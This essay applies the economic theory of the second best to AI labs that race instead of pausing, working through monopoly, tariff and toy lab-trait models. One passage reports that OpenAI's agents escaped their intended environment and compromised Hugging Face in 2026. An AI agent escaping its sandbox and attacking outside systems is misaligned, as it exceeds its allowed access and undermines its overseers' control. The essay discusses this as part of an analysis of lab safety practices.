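# The Theory of the Second Best and AI Labs That Copy Part of an Ideal

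## The second-best problem and the AI lab that cannot stop

The theory of the second best, which Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster published in 1956, is a result in welfare economics, the study of which economic arrangements leave people better off. It holds that when at least one condition of an ideal cannot be met, meeting the others may make matters worse than leaving them unmet. Stephen Turnovsky's encyclopedia entry *Theory of Second Best* traces the idea to Vilfredo Pareto's work on free trade and protection in the early twentieth century, and credits Lipsey and Lancaster with the more formal analysis. Economists apply the theory to taxes, trade and monopoly. A company that builds advanced AI may face a similar problem if it copies much of what a perfectly cautious developer would do but believes it cannot stop.

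### The polluting monopolist

Some monopolists sell products that harm bystanders, and the textbook example is a factory that pollutes. *Monopoly Power, Political Power, and the Market for Bads* (Hemel, 2017) uses the example of a brewer, since drinking also harms people other than the drinker, through car crashes and publicly funded medical care. The monopolist keeps output low and the price high, so people go without beer even though they would gladly pay what it costs to make. But the price also leaves out the harm to others, which pushes output the other way, towards too much.

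In Hemel's example, a beer costs 2 to make. The keenest buyer would pay about 10 for one, and each further buyer would pay 1 less. Competing brewers drive the price down to 2 and sell 8 beers, while a monopolist earns most by charging 6 and selling 4. If each beer also does 5 of harm to other people, its full cost is 7 and only 3 beers are worth making. The monopolist then makes one beer too many, at a loss to society of 0.5, while the competing brewers make five too many, at a loss of 12.5. A regulator who breaks up the monopoly without addressing the harm makes the loss 25 times as large.

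The standard remedy for the harm is a tax equal to it, here 5 a beer. With both competition and the tax, brewers sell exactly 3 beers and the loss disappears. But the tax alone can also backfire. A monopolist who has to pay it cuts output from 4 beers to 1.5, which is too few, and the loss rises from 0.5 to about 1.1.

| Loss to society when each beer does 5 of harm | No tax | Tax equal to the harm |
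|---|---|---|
| Monopoly | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| Competition | 12.5 | 0 |

Competition with the tax is the *first best*, the best outcome when every condition of the ideal can be met. The *second best* is the best outcome possible when at least one condition cannot be met. If the legislature will never pass the tax, the monopoly is the better of the two remaining arrangements. The table also shows an *interaction*, where the value of one condition depends on whether another is present. Introducing competition produces a gain of 1.1 with the tax and a loss of 12 without it. The best tax can also depend on whether the monopoly remains. If nobody can break up the monopoly, a tax of 2 brings output to exactly 3 beers, while the full tax of 5 cuts output too far.

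This doesn't make monopoly good in general. Hemel calls the neatest version of the example, in which a harm of 4 makes the monopolist's output exactly right, "jerry-rigged". With the same numbers, breaking up the monopoly helps whenever the harm is below 2 a beer, and at a harm of 6 the full tax on the monopolist becomes an improvement. *Cap and Trade Policies in the Presence of Monopoly and Distortionary Taxation* (Fullerton and Metcalf, 2002) recounts the economist James Buchanan's 1969 point that nobody can tell in advance whether taxing a polluting monopolist is desirable, because correcting for monopoly requires more output and correcting for pollution requires less. *Do Lower Prices For Polluting Goods Make Environmental Externalities Worse?* (Brennan, 1999) points out that if the monopolist already makes less than the best quantity, charging for the pollution widens the shortfall.

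Real industries can behave this way. Fowlie, Reguant and Ryan (2016), in *Market-Based Emissions Regulation and Industry Dynamics*, studied policies to limit greenhouse gases from American cement plants. They found that making producers bear the full cost of their emissions could lower welfare, because such policies worsened the effects of market power at home and shifted some emissions to producers abroad.

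Settling for the second best can also make the first best politically harder to reach. In 2016, to keep beer prices down, the US Justice Department let Anheuser-Busch InBev buy its rival brewer SABMiller only if it gave up SABMiller's American business. Hemel thinks that was a mistake, and tentatively favours letting makers of harmful goods merge in some circumstances. But one danger he lists is that richer brewers would have more political power, which would make a proper tax even less likely.

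### The ideal lab and the partial copy

Frontier AI labs, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, train AI models at or near the limit of what any existing model can do. Some of their research leaders think the work could end in catastrophe. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who believes that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring (getting an AI system to behave as intended, and noticing when it does not) well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans in the next decade at more than 10%.

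The labs are nevertheless racing, developing AI capabilities as fast as possible because their rivals are doing the same. Governments also push them to move fast. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026 that America could not pause because China would not.

Against this, imagine an *ideal lab*, a developer with every trait of a perfectly cautious actor. Five traits will do for a working description:

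1. It stops when safeguards lag. If its models become more dangerous than its protections can handle, it halts development until the protections catch up.
2. It withholds dangerous know-how, such as methods that would help a reckless developer build a powerful system sooner.
3. It lets outsiders inspect it, with enough access to find what the lab has missed or would prefer to hide.
4. It shares safety findings, with competitors as well as friends.
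5. It keeps its promises, including those that have become expensive.

Other people would draw up the list differently. *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* (Yudkowsky, 2022) uses six headings for a similar purpose. More important here, the other four traits may depend on the first, readiness to stop. An inspector who finds a serious fault at the ideal lab can expect work to stop. The ideal lab also has time to separate findings that make everyone safer from those that mainly help others go faster. If a lab isn't ready to stop, inspection or sharing may do less good, or some harm.

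A *partial copy* is a lab that adopts some but not all of the ideal lab's traits. This section is about a lab that lacks the first trait because it believes it must race. The *gap* on a trait is the distance between such a lab's actual conduct and the ideal lab's.

Anthropic comes close to this description. In September 2023 it introduced its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. The first version included the first trait, at least on paper. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. In February 2026 the company replaced this approach. It now separates what it plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. On those recommendations, the July version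 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) states that the company "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Its main reason is that a lab that paused alone might let developers with weaker protections set the pace. That claim needs to be tested separately, but the effect it describes resembles the leakage that Fowlie and colleagues found in cement.

The policy lacks an unconditional readiness to stop, but it keeps much of the rest of the ideal in modified form, including some inspection, some sharing and a weaker form of promise. Anthropic commits to publishing reports on its models' risks, with sensitive details redacted, and to having outside experts review them in certain circumstances. It also sets public safety goals and promises to grade its own progress, but describes the goals as "not hard commitments". Some of its other commitments apply only where it can be confident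 that other relevant developers are also following the industry-wide recommendations.

A lab may fail to stop because of competition, but also because it has trouble recognising the right moment. When Anthropic (2026) announced the change, it also reported that its capability thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests were too weak to show that the risk was high. A large laboratory trial was also inconclusive, partly because stronger models had appeared by the time such studies finished. The ideal lab would presumably stop when in doubt, but Anthropic applied the relevant safeguards as a precaution and carried on.

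"Cannot stop" is also a matter of degree. OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development in 2026 after its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A lab can halt one line of work for a while and still be racing. A lab that copies only part of the ideal lacks the disposition to stay stopped until its safeguards catch up, whatever its rivals do.

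### What the question is

If a lab will not stop when its safeguards lag, which of the other four traits (withholding dangerous know-how, admitting inspectors, sharing safety findings, keeping promises) still reduce risk, and which can raise it?

The right comparison for a lab with a given trait is the same lab without it, because the ideal lab is not an available option. The relevant risk is the total from all developers, since a trait that makes one lab safer may change what its rivals do. Anthropic counts risk the same way when it argues that what matters to society is the risk from the whole field. A racing lab might also do best with more or less of a trait than the ideal lab has, just as the monopolist needed a tax of 2 where a competitive market needed 5.

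The second-best claim is that a half measure can be worse than none. In the beer market, for example, the regulator made things worse by breaking up the monopoly. This claim is stronger than two others that resemble it. The first is that ideals are unattainable. No lab will ever be perfectly cautious, but that alone doesn't settle whether it should try to be more cautious. The second is that half measures often achieve little. A vague safety report may achieve nothing, which is a reason to expect little from it but hardly a reason to object to it.

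The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz has a reply that limits the claim. If people describe the possible outcomes by the features that are valuable in themselves, and more of each feature is always better, then the best achievable outcome is plausibly the one closest to the ideal. This seems right, but most of the five traits are valuable mainly for their effects. Inspection is worth having because it prevents disasters, and there would be little reason to have it in a setting where it prevented none and made everyone careless. Promise-keeping is the most likely exception, since many people think it has some worth of its own.

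No known published work explicitly applies the theorem to AI labs. However, *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think* separates the theorem's mathematical model from its economic interpretation and argues that the model can be used in many other domains. Two studies of AI also take different approaches to closely related problems.

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models two companies, one that builds a general-purpose AI system and one that adapts it for a particular use. The government sets a weak safety standard for the second company only. The first can then spend very little on safety, because the second must make up the difference to meet the standard. In the paper's worked example, the finished product ends up less safe than it would have been with no regulation. The partial measure in this case is a law, and it is worse than no measure,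 whereas the theorem concerns any ideal with a missing condition.

The other related paper is about fairness in automated decisions. In *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective*, Fazelpour and Lipton (2020) criticise the habit of imagining a perfectly just world, measuring how far the present one falls short, and closing whatever gaps appear. A just society might ignore race altogether, but an unjust one should not necessarily abolish its race-conscious policies, since some of them exist to repair earlier injustice.

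Applying the theorem to a racing lab is therefore an inference from the theorem itself, models of AI races and what the labs have done. The theorem alone gives this inference limited support. In *Economic Policy With and Without Maximizing Rules*, Lipsey describes the 1956 result as purely negative, because it gives a reason not to use the rules of the ideal case to guide piecemeal change but leaves open what to do instead. Fazelpour and Lipton suggest starting with the causes of the actual problem and treating the ideal as a hypothesis about what might fix it, to be revised if the fix fails. For a racing lab, that means working out how each trait changes the behaviour of rivals, the public and the lab's own staff.

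## How the Lipsey–Lancaster theorem works

In the beer market, the right tax was 5 a beer under competition but 2 under monopoly. The theorem shows that this kind of dependence is normal, and its proof takes about a page of calculus.

### Origins in the study of tariffs

Economists met special cases of the result long before anyone stated it in general. After Pareto, Paul Samuelson discussed the idea in 1947. The most striking examples came from trade. In 1950 Jacob Viner studied customs unions, in which countries drop the tariffs between them but keep those on everyone else. A member may then switch from a cheap supplier outside the union to a more expensive one inside it, because only the outsider still pays the tariff. The world then makes the same goods at a higher cost, even though there are fewer tariffs.

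*The General Theory of Second Best* (Lipsey and Lancaster, 1956) also describes a 1955 article by Andrew Ozga. Ozga imagined three countries with tariffs, and goods that people always consume together, so that output of all the goods rises or falls at once. If only one country switches to free trade, world output of every consumer good can fall.

Lipsey was reading Ozga's article in his office at the London School of Economics when he realised that several economists were finding the same thing in different settings. In *Reflections on the general theory of second best at its golden jubilee*, Lipsey (2007) recalls that Lancaster then walked in, said that a similar thought had occurred to him while reading Samuelson, and worked out a proof that afternoon. Harry Johnson, an editor of the journal that published their article, persuaded them to combine the proof with a survey of existing cases.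 *A Note on the Origins of The General Theory of Second Best* (Gradoz, 2025) compares this account with Lancaster's, in which the two men had the idea at the same moment and worked on it separately until Johnson brought them together. Either way, they were in a hurry, and the printed article contained several mathematical slips, which later reprints corrected.

### The derivation

Let x₁ to xₙ be quantities that someone can choose, such as the amounts of n different goods. The function F(x₁,…,xₙ) gives the value of each combination, usually social welfare in economics. A second function, Φ(x₁,…,xₙ), describes what is possible, and equals zero for the combinations that use exactly the available resources. The task is to maximize F while keeping Φ at zero.

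Write Fᵢ for the extra value from a little more of good i when everything else stays the same, and Φᵢ for the extra resources which that little more uses up. These are the partial derivatives of F and Φ. The usual method is to form a new function, the Lagrangian, by subtracting the constraint multiplied by an unknown number λ:

L = F − λΦ

At the best combination, a small change in any one quantity leaves L unchanged, so Fᵢ = λΦᵢ for every good. The multiplier λ measures how much value a little more of the resource would add. Dividing each equation by the one for good n removes λ:

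Fᵢ/Fₙ = Φᵢ/Φₙ

The left side is the amount of good n that people would give up for a little more of good i. The right side is the amount of good n that the economy has to give up to produce that extra amount. Suppose people would give up three loaves of bread for another fish, and catching the fish requires giving up only two. Catching it then leaves them better off by a loaf, so the existing combination isn't the best one. Such gains are possible unless the two sides are equal. Economists call these equations the Paretian conditions, and together they describe the first best.

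Now suppose that something blocks the condition for good 1:

F₁/Fₙ = kΦ₁/Φₙ, with k not equal to 1

If k is 2, people value another unit of good 1 at twice what it costs to make, perhaps because a monopolist charges double or because a tax doubles the price. To find the best combination that is still possible, add this as a second constraint, with its own multiplier μ:

L′ = F − βΦ − μ(F₁/Fₙ − kΦ₁/Φₙ)

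Here β does the job that λ did before, though its value will usually be different. Setting the derivative for each good to zero gives

Fᵢ − βΦᵢ − μHᵢ = 0

where Hᵢ stands for the effect of a little more of good i on the blocked condition:

Hᵢ = (FₙF₁ᵢ − F₁Fₙᵢ)/Fₙ² − k(ΦₙΦ₁ᵢ − Φ₁Φₙᵢ)/Φₙ²

The terms with two subscripts are second derivatives. F₁ᵢ, for example, is the change in the value of another unit of good 1 when people have a little more of good i. If good 1 is fish and good i is lemons, F₁ᵢ is probably positive. The first-best conditions contain no second derivatives, but these conditions do because the new constraint involves rates of exchange, which may change with the quantity of each good.

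Dividing by the equation for good n, as before, gives the second-best condition:

Fᵢ/Fₙ = (Φᵢ/Φₙ) × [1 + μHᵢ/(βΦᵢ)] / [1 + μHₙ/(βΦₙ)]

The old condition for good i still holds only if the two bracketed expressions are equal. They would be equal if μ were zero, but that would restore the original equations, and good 1 would then meet its condition, which the constraint rules out. So they are equal only if Hᵢ/Φᵢ = Hₙ/Φₙ, which means that a unit of resources shifts the blocked condition by the same amount whether it goes into good i or good n, and nothing in the problem makes that likely. Lipsey and Lancaster conclude that the other Paretian conditions, "although still attainable, are, in general, no longer desirable".

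The main exception is when F and Φ are separable, meaning that each is a sum of separate terms, one for each good. The amount of lemons then has no effect on the value or cost of another fish. In this case, Hᵢ is zero for every good except 1 and n, so the first-best condition still holds between any two of the other goods. But the condition linking each of them to good n usually fails, because good n is part of the blocked condition.

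The philosopher David Wiens sets out this proof in *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think* and points out the easily missed assumption that F and Φ are continuous, so a small change in the quantities makes only a small change in value. Popular illustrations of the theorem tend to lack this continuity. For example, someone who wants a new silver Rolls-Royce may well prefer a year-old black Mercedes to a new silver Ford, though the Ford has two of the three desired features. Few people would find that surprising, but the theorem covers smooth problems, where getting as near as possible to the ideal seems a much safer policy.

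### A tariff that nobody can remove

Lipsey summarises an example from the 1956 article that applies the theorem. A small country produces only good X and trades some of it for goods Y and Z at fixed world prices. It has a tariff on Z that nobody can remove, and the problem is to find the best tariff on Y.

Free trade in Y is the first-best answer. To calculate the second-best tariff on Y, suppose that households spend a third of their money on each good, the government returns the tariff revenue to them, and the tariff on Z is 100%, so k = 2. If welfare under complete free trade is 100, then welfare with a 100% tariff on Y as well is 94.5. Abolishing the tariff on Y raises welfare to 95.2, but cutting it to 33%, the second-best rate, raises welfare to 96.1. With no tariff on Y, households buy too much Y compared with Z. A moderate tariff reduces this distortion but creates a smaller one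 between Y and X.

The answer changes with the way people use the goods. Lipsey distinguishes three cases:

- If Y is a substitute for both X and Z, the best tariff on it lies between zero and the tariff on Z, as in the calculation above.
- If people use Y together with X, the best tariff on Y is higher than the one on Z. People consume too much X because it is the only untaxed good, and making Y expensive discourages them.
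- If people use Y together with Z, the government should subsidise Y, since cheap Y encourages people to buy the overtaxed Z.

The same unremovable tariff can therefore call for a high tariff on Y, a low one or a subsidy.

### Two gaps in one lab

The same logic is easier to see with only two quantities. Let u be a lab's gap on readiness to stop and v its gap on sharing safety findings, with 0 for the ideal lab's conduct and 1 for the lab's present conduct. Suppose the loss to the world is

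L = u² + v² − 1.6uv

The numbers are invented. The first two terms make each gap harmful by itself. The third term is the interaction, and its minus sign means that each gap offsets some of the harm from the other. This could happen if a racing lab's safety findings also helped its rivals go faster, so that withholding them had some benefit.

With both gaps open, the loss is 1 + 1 − 1.6 = 0.4. If the lab closes both, it falls to 0. But if the lab keeps racing and starts to share exactly as the ideal lab would, u stays at 1, v falls to 0, and the loss rises to 1. The best this lab can do is v = 0.8, with a loss of 0.36. Rewriting the formula shows why:

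L = (v − 0.8u)² + 0.36u²

The first term is the loss from a mismatch between the traits, and it disappears when v is 0.8 times u. The second is the loss from racing, which no choice of v can reduce. A lab that shares a little more than it does now moves v closer to 0.8u. If it shares so much that v falls below 0.6, the loss is higher than when it started.

Everything depends on the interaction term. Replacing it gives these results for a lab that goes on racing:

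| Interaction | Loss with both gaps open | Loss after closing only the second | Best v while u = 1 | Loss at the best v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.6uv | 0.4 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.36 |
| none | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| +uv | 3 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.75 |

Without an interaction term, the traits are separable, and the lab should share as much as the ideal lab does, whether or not it races. If the interaction term has a plus sign, each gap makes the other worse, and closing the sharing gap removes two thirds of the loss. The best v is then below zero, so if a negative gap makes sense for the trait, the racing lab should share more than the ideal lab would, to make up for its racing.

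Sharing can still reduce the loss when the interaction term is negative. If the term is −cuv, closing the second gap changes the loss from 2 − c to 1, which is an improvement whenever c is below 1. At c = 0.5, the racing lab does best with v = 0.25, but full sharing still cuts the loss from 1.5 to 1. The effect also depends on how secretive the lab is to begin with. With the original c = 1.6, a lab that started at v = 2 would cut the loss from 1.8 to 1 by sharing fully.

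Because the formula treats the gaps alike, a lab that became ready to stop but remained secretive would also raise the loss from 0.4 to 1, which is hard to believe of a real lab. The example proves only that closing one gap *can* backfire in a smooth and simple problem where closing both is ideal.

The lab example also differs from the theorem in that the theorem blocks a condition on rates of exchange, whereas the racing lab is stuck at a particular level of one trait. The same general rule for v applies to both labs, which is to keep adjusting it until small changes no longer lower the loss. The ideal lab reaches that point at v = 0 and the racing lab at v = 0.8, so a partial copy fails because it uses the ideal lab's level. Wiens complains that political theorists often treat any obstacle to an ideal as enough to trigger the theorem, when only some kinds of obstacle lead to surprising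 departures from the ideal.

### What does not follow

The theorem concerns where the best available point lies, so it doesn't imply that partial improvement usually does harm. A move can miss that point and still be worth making. In the tariff example, free trade in Y was not the best policy, but it was better than a 100% tariff. The derivation doesn't show how often a partial move helps or hurts. Whether it helps depends on conditions such as the size of the move and the strength of the interaction, which need separate treatment.

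Lipsey and Lancaster write that a situation in which more of the conditions hold is not necessarily, or even likely, better than one in which fewer hold. "Not necessarily" follows from the proof, but "likely" can cause confusion because the proof contains no probabilities. It is best read as meaning that neither situation can be presumed better. In the same passage, they say that removing one obstacle among many may raise welfare, lower it or leave it unchanged.

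The theorem also doesn't recommend further departures from the ideal in general. Lipsey and Lancaster stress that nothing general can be said about their direction or size. If a tax on one good can't be removed, some other goods may need a higher tax, some a lower one and some a subsidy. Making the departures equal isn't a reliable rule either, because an economy in which every industry is monopolised to the same degree isn't necessarily better than one in which the degree varies. An AI lab therefore can't conclude from the theorem that because it races anyway, it may as well be secretive and break its promises too.

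### The critics and the blackboard

Fifty years after the article, Lipsey answered the main criticisms and accepted several. One critic had objected that real monopolists do not charge a fixed multiple k of their costs, since the multiple changes with demand. Lipsey agreed and said that k was only an illustration. Others pointed out that the theorem loses its force where parts of the economy are separable. He agreed, but knew of few, if any, empirical demonstrations of separability. Another complaint was that the theory assumes a benevolent government. He replied that the proof predicts a policy's results whatever the motives behind it.

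A more practical criticism is that policymakers could remove a distortion instead of working around it. If the problem is a monopoly, for example, breaking it up would remove the second-best question. Lipsey replied that real economies contain many distortions, and that governments did not create all of them. He listed nine broad types, including poor information, firms with the power to set prices, and side effects on bystanders. Governments can't feasibly remove them all at once, and removing only some brings the second-best problem back. The economist Arnold Harberger had argued in 1971 that this is manageable, because only a small share of activities are both seriously distorted and affected by any given policy. Lipsey doubted this. He put the distorted share of the economy at close to 100%, and thought that anyone who expects a policy to affect only a few markets should have to show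 it case by case.

The most sweeping objection is that the theory cannot be applied in practice. *Welfare Economics and Second-Best Theory*, an article in the *Cato Journal*, argues that it belongs to one particular theoretical model and cannot advance the analysis of public issues, which call for plausible reasoning, not proofs. The derivation supports this objection, because a government using the second-best condition would have to know Hᵢ for every good, and so how each good affects the value and cost of the others. No government knows this, and nobody can look up the 1.6 in the two-trait formula either.

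Lipsey's own work contains a reply, though not one addressed to this article. He agrees that nobody can calculate the second best for a whole economy, and adds that when firms are inventing new technology under uncertainty, economists can't even define the most efficient use of resources in advance. But the first-best rules come from the same abstract theory, and the theorem is only a warning against relying on them. In *Economic Policy With and Without Maximizing Rules*, he says he would never have given policy advice to anyone if he had thought that policy meant finding the full second-best optimum and otherwise doing nothing.

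Lipsey instead recommends that advisers pursue a narrower goal than the welfare of all society, such as cutting harmful emissions by a given amount at the least cost. They should combine theory with evidence and judgement, and watch for side effects in places that seem unrelated. If a factory's smoke clearly does net harm, the government can tax it without first working out every connection to the rest of the economy. If advisers have no idea which direction would be an improvement, he advises leaving things as they are.

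Lipsey also answers the charge that second-best reasoning can excuse any policy, however foolish. He replies that first-best reasoning can also excuse bad advice, such as telling a poor country to end its sugar subsidies when subsidised American sugar will then wipe out the industry and leave its workers unemployed. He still treats departures from a competitive market as undesirable unless someone makes a well-reasoned and persuasive case for them. The theorem neither supports nor undermines this presumption, which rests on the long record of markets compared with the alternatives.

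This reply seems good enough for using the theorem to defeat the argument that a racing lab should do something simply because the ideal lab would. A single theoretical counterexample is enough to refute a general rule. But the theorem doesn't support a lab that says sharing would do harm in its own case. That lab has to explain how the harm would come about and give some reason to think it outweighs the good that sharing does by itself. In the two-trait formula, it would have to show that c is above 1, not merely that the sign is negative.

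## When moving closer to an ideal is an improvement

Before 1956, most economists thought it wise to satisfy the conditions for an ideal economy wherever they could, one market at a time. Lipsey and Lancaster's article that year seems to have come as a shock, according to the entry on second best in The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics (2008). Economists then worked out when the piecemeal approach is still sound, and found several partial steps toward the ideal that are safe under fairly strict conditions. Philosophers have since asked when partial steps toward moral and political ideals are sound.

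### Traits that do not interact

The simplest of these conditions is separability, which *Welfare Economics and the Theory of Second Best* (Davis and Whinston, 1962) introduced to the debate. If a lab's traits didn't interact, it could close each gap between itself and the ideal without considering the others, and racing wouldn't justify secrecy.

However, the costs have to be separable as well as the benefits. Lipsey (2012), in *A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory*, gives an example with three goods, X, Y and Z. People's total enjoyment is the sum of what they get from each good, and all three cost the same to make from a shared stock of resources. X has no tax, and Y has a 100% tax that nobody can remove. Although the amount of Y doesn't affect anyone's enjoyment of Z, the best tax on Z is 26%, and abolishing a tax on Z of up to 61% lowers welfare. When Z becomes cheaper, people pay for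 it partly by buying less Y, and they already buy too little Y.

Lipsey warns that following first-best rules in such cases can do serious harm. The harm in this example is modest, since abolishing a 26% tax on Z is about as bad as losing 1% of the economy's resources. But the same mechanism could operate inside a lab. If inspection and the sharing of safety findings need the same few experts' time, more of one means less of the other, even if their benefits simply add together.

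Complete separability is rare, but a problem is more likely to split into groups of things that interact with each other and hardly at all with anything outside the group. Goodin (2012), in *The Bioethics of Second Best*, lists this kind of decomposition as a partial solution. For example, education, health and employment belong together because educated people make healthier choices and healthy people find it easier to keep a job. A government should plan for all three together, but it can probably leave coastal defences to a different department. Laroque and Gauthier's *Separability and public finance* sets out assumptions about separability and information under which the best policy follows first-best rules even in a second-best world.

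Goodin also points out that the problem disappears if only one criterion matters, because the second best is then whatever comes closest to the first best on that criterion. But a lab that counts only the risk of catastrophe can still face the problem, because its means of reducing that risk can interact. Goodin borrows an example from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein in which health is the only goal, yet rules to stop the spread of AIDS and hepatitis among health workers can do harm by making care more expensive, so that fewer people get it and some die as a result.

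### Shrinking every gap together

If traits do interact, a lab can still move safely by shrinking all of its gaps by the same fraction. This works if the loss is convex, which means that a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. (Economists usually state the same condition for value, which is then concave.) Let g be the list of present gaps, 0 the ideal, and s the fraction of each gap that remains. Then

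L(sg) ≤ sL(g) + (1 − s)L(0) ≤ L(g)

The first step is the definition of convexity. The second holds because no point has a lower loss than the ideal.

In the two-trait example, the lab starts with both gaps at 1 and a loss of 0.4. Halving both gaps lowers the loss to 0.25 + 0.25 − 0.4 = 0.1, whereas closing only the second raises it to 1. The lab doesn't need to know how the traits interact for halving both gaps to help. If the interaction were +uv instead of −1.6uv, halving both would cut the loss from 3 to 0.75.

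This result requires the constrained trait to move too, so the proof covers only as much extra sharing as the lab can match with less racing. It doesn't apply to a lab that can't slow down at all, since that lab's first gap stays at 1 whatever it does with the second. If the lab can slow down a little, so that both gaps shrink by a tenth, the loss falls to 0.32. But if it slows down by a tenth and then shares as fully as the ideal lab would, the loss is 0.81, about twice what it was at the start.

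Convexity can also fail. If a country that drives on the left wants to drive on the right, having half the drivers switch is much worse than having none switch. Moving closer to the ideal can make things worse if the loss rises anywhere on the straight line between the present position and the ideal, as it often does with rules that work only when everyone follows them.

The equivalent result for tariffs is stronger. Raimondos-Møller and Woodland (2006), in *Steepest Ascent Tariff Reforms*, describe the proportional cut as the most general finding in the field. Let t be the list of tariffs and S a table showing how purchases of each good respond to each price, once households have compensation for the change in their cost of living. A small proportional cut in all tariffs then changes welfare by

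−(t·St / H) × the size of the cut

where H is positive as long as people who become better off spend more in total, valued at world prices. Standard consumer theory guarantees that t·St is never positive, so no step on the way to free trade does any harm. This doesn't depend on convexity, but it does assume that world prices are fixed and that the country behaves like a single household. With many households, some could lose even if the total rises.

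In the earlier tariff example, the tariff on Z was assumed to be fixed. If it can be changed, even a modest cut to both tariffs raises welfare more than the best change to the tariff on Y alone. With tariffs of 100% on both goods, welfare was 94.5. Changing only the tariff on Y could raise it to 96.1 at most, while cutting both tariffs by a quarter raises it to 96.4 and halving both raises it to 98.1.

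A proportional cut is safe, but it usually isn't the best reform available. Raimondos-Møller and Woodland show that when a government can adjust the tax on every traded good, the small reform with the largest gain always raises at least one rate while lowering another. Only relative prices matter in their model, so it helps to make an undertaxed good more expensive as well as an overtaxed one cheaper. Similarly, in the two-trait example, if a lab races but already shares everything the ideal lab would, it improves fastest by racing less and sharing less.

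### Starting with the largest distortion

Another rule is to reduce the worst distortion first. Hatta (1977), in *A Recommendation for a Better Tariff Structure*, proved that a small country gains by cutting its highest tariff to the level of its second highest. Economists call this the concertina theorem because the range of tariffs closes up from the top. Hatta assumes that tariffs are the country's only distortions and that people do not buy less of any good as they get richer. The good with the highest tariff and any goods the country doesn't trade must also each be a substitute for every other good, in both production and consumption.

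A tariff is the difference between what buyers would pay for another unit of a good and what it costs the country to import it. Cutting the highest tariff shifts spending from goods where this difference is smaller to the good where it is largest, so each shift produces a gain. If the tariff on Z in the earlier example stays at 100%, cutting the tariff on Y from 150% to 100% raises welfare from 92.3 to 94.5.

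The assumption about substitutes is essential. Suppose a country has a 100% tariff on cars, a 90% tariff on bicycles and no tariff on petrol. If it cuts the tariff on cars to 90%, people give up some bicycles and spend the money on cars and petrol. The switch from bicycles to cars brings a small gain, but the switch to petrol brings a loss, because people already buy too much of the one untaxed good. The loss can easily exceed the gain.

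A racing lab's largest gap is probably in its readiness to stop, so following the rule would mean working on the trait that the lab says it can't change. The rule doesn't justify closing smaller gaps while the largest stays open. In the tariff example, cutting Y's tariff from 33% to zero while Z's is stuck at 100% closes only the smaller gap, and it lowers welfare.

It is also unclear how to rank a lab's gaps from the ideal. Tariffs are easy to rank because they are all percentages of a price, but secrecy and speed have no common unit. A lab that picks its own scale can probably make the gap that is most convenient to close look like the largest.

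### Acting without knowing the direction

Davis and Whinston complained in *Piecemeal Policy in the Theory of Second Best* (1967) that most work on the subject assumed the policymaker knew everything. In *Towards a Theory of Third-Best* (2017, first appeared in 1977), Ng asks what to do in "informational poverty", where a policymaker knows that other markets have distortions but has no idea whether they call for setting her own market's tax above or below the first-best level.

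Ng recommends following the first-best rule anyway. He assumes that value is concave, so each further step away from the best tax does more damage than the one before. If the best tax is equally likely to lie above or below the first-best level, moving in either direction would lose more if wrong than it would gain if right. The first-best rule therefore has the highest expected value, even though the tax it sets will almost certainly not be the best one.

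The two-trait example gives the same answer. Suppose a racing lab thinks the interaction is equally likely to be −1.6uv or +1.6uv. With u at 1, the two interaction terms cancel and the expected loss is 1 + v². This is 2 at the lab's present level of sharing and 1 if it shares as the ideal lab would. On Ng's assumptions, a lab that knows nothing about the direction of the interaction should copy the ideal lab.

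This reasoning has been influential. Lipsey quotes a report in which the Australian government's Productivity Commission wrote that following first-best rules and ignoring distortions that nobody can change will be "close to the mark".

Lipsey's main objection is that Ng assumes an unrealistic starting point. In Ng's diagrams, the whole economy is at the first best until a distortion appears outside the policymaker's market, and she then asks whether to depart from the first-best rule in her own. Real policymakers always start with some existing tax that was probably never at its first-best level, and they don't know whether the best tax is higher or lower. By Ng's own logic, changing the tax in either direction then has a negative expected value, so they should leave it alone.

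In their later joint paper, *Concluding Comments to the Debate*, Lipsey and Ng agree that both theories are formally correct. Lipsey thinks Ng's rule applies only where the first-best rule is already in force, while Ng thinks it applies either way. They therefore disagree about whether a reason not to abandon the first-best rule is also a reason to adopt it.

This step depends on what the policymaker is ignorant about. If the two interactions are equally likely, the best v is equally likely to be 0.8 or −0.8. These values lie on opposite sides of the ideal lab's 0, so Ng's conclusion follows even for a lab that starts at 1. If the lab thinks the best v is as likely to be above 1 as below it, Lipsey's conclusion follows. Both beliefs assume something about where the best v lies, so neither is pure ignorance.

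The choice between them should probably depend on how the lab arrived at its present level of secrecy. If it adjusted that level over many years in response to actual harm, there is some reason to expect the best level to be nearby. There is much less reason to expect this if the lab chose the level to protect its profits.

Lipsey's presumption in favour of the status quo is also weak for small steps. In the original two-trait example, a step of 0.1 from v = 1 lowers the loss by 0.03 if the direction is right and raises it by 0.05 if it is wrong. A lab breaks even on average if it picks the right direction five times in eight, so even fairly weak evidence is enough to justify a small step.

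Lipsey also criticizes the assumption that the welfare curve is concave. If welfare fell faster and faster as the tax on one good rose, a high enough tax on peanuts could reduce the whole community's welfare to zero. In reality, people would stop buying peanuts and the damage would stop growing, so the curve must flatten out at some point. Once it starts to flatten, a small step in an unknown direction raises welfare on average, so the argument for staying put no longer holds.

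In Lipsey's three-good example, the bend comes at a tax of about 135% on Z, and he admits that it may not matter much in practice. The economist W. C. Woo defended Ng by arguing that small departures from the first-best rule stay on the concave part of the curve. Lipsey replied in *Generality Versus Context Specificity* that Woo, like Ng, assumes an economy that starts at the first best.

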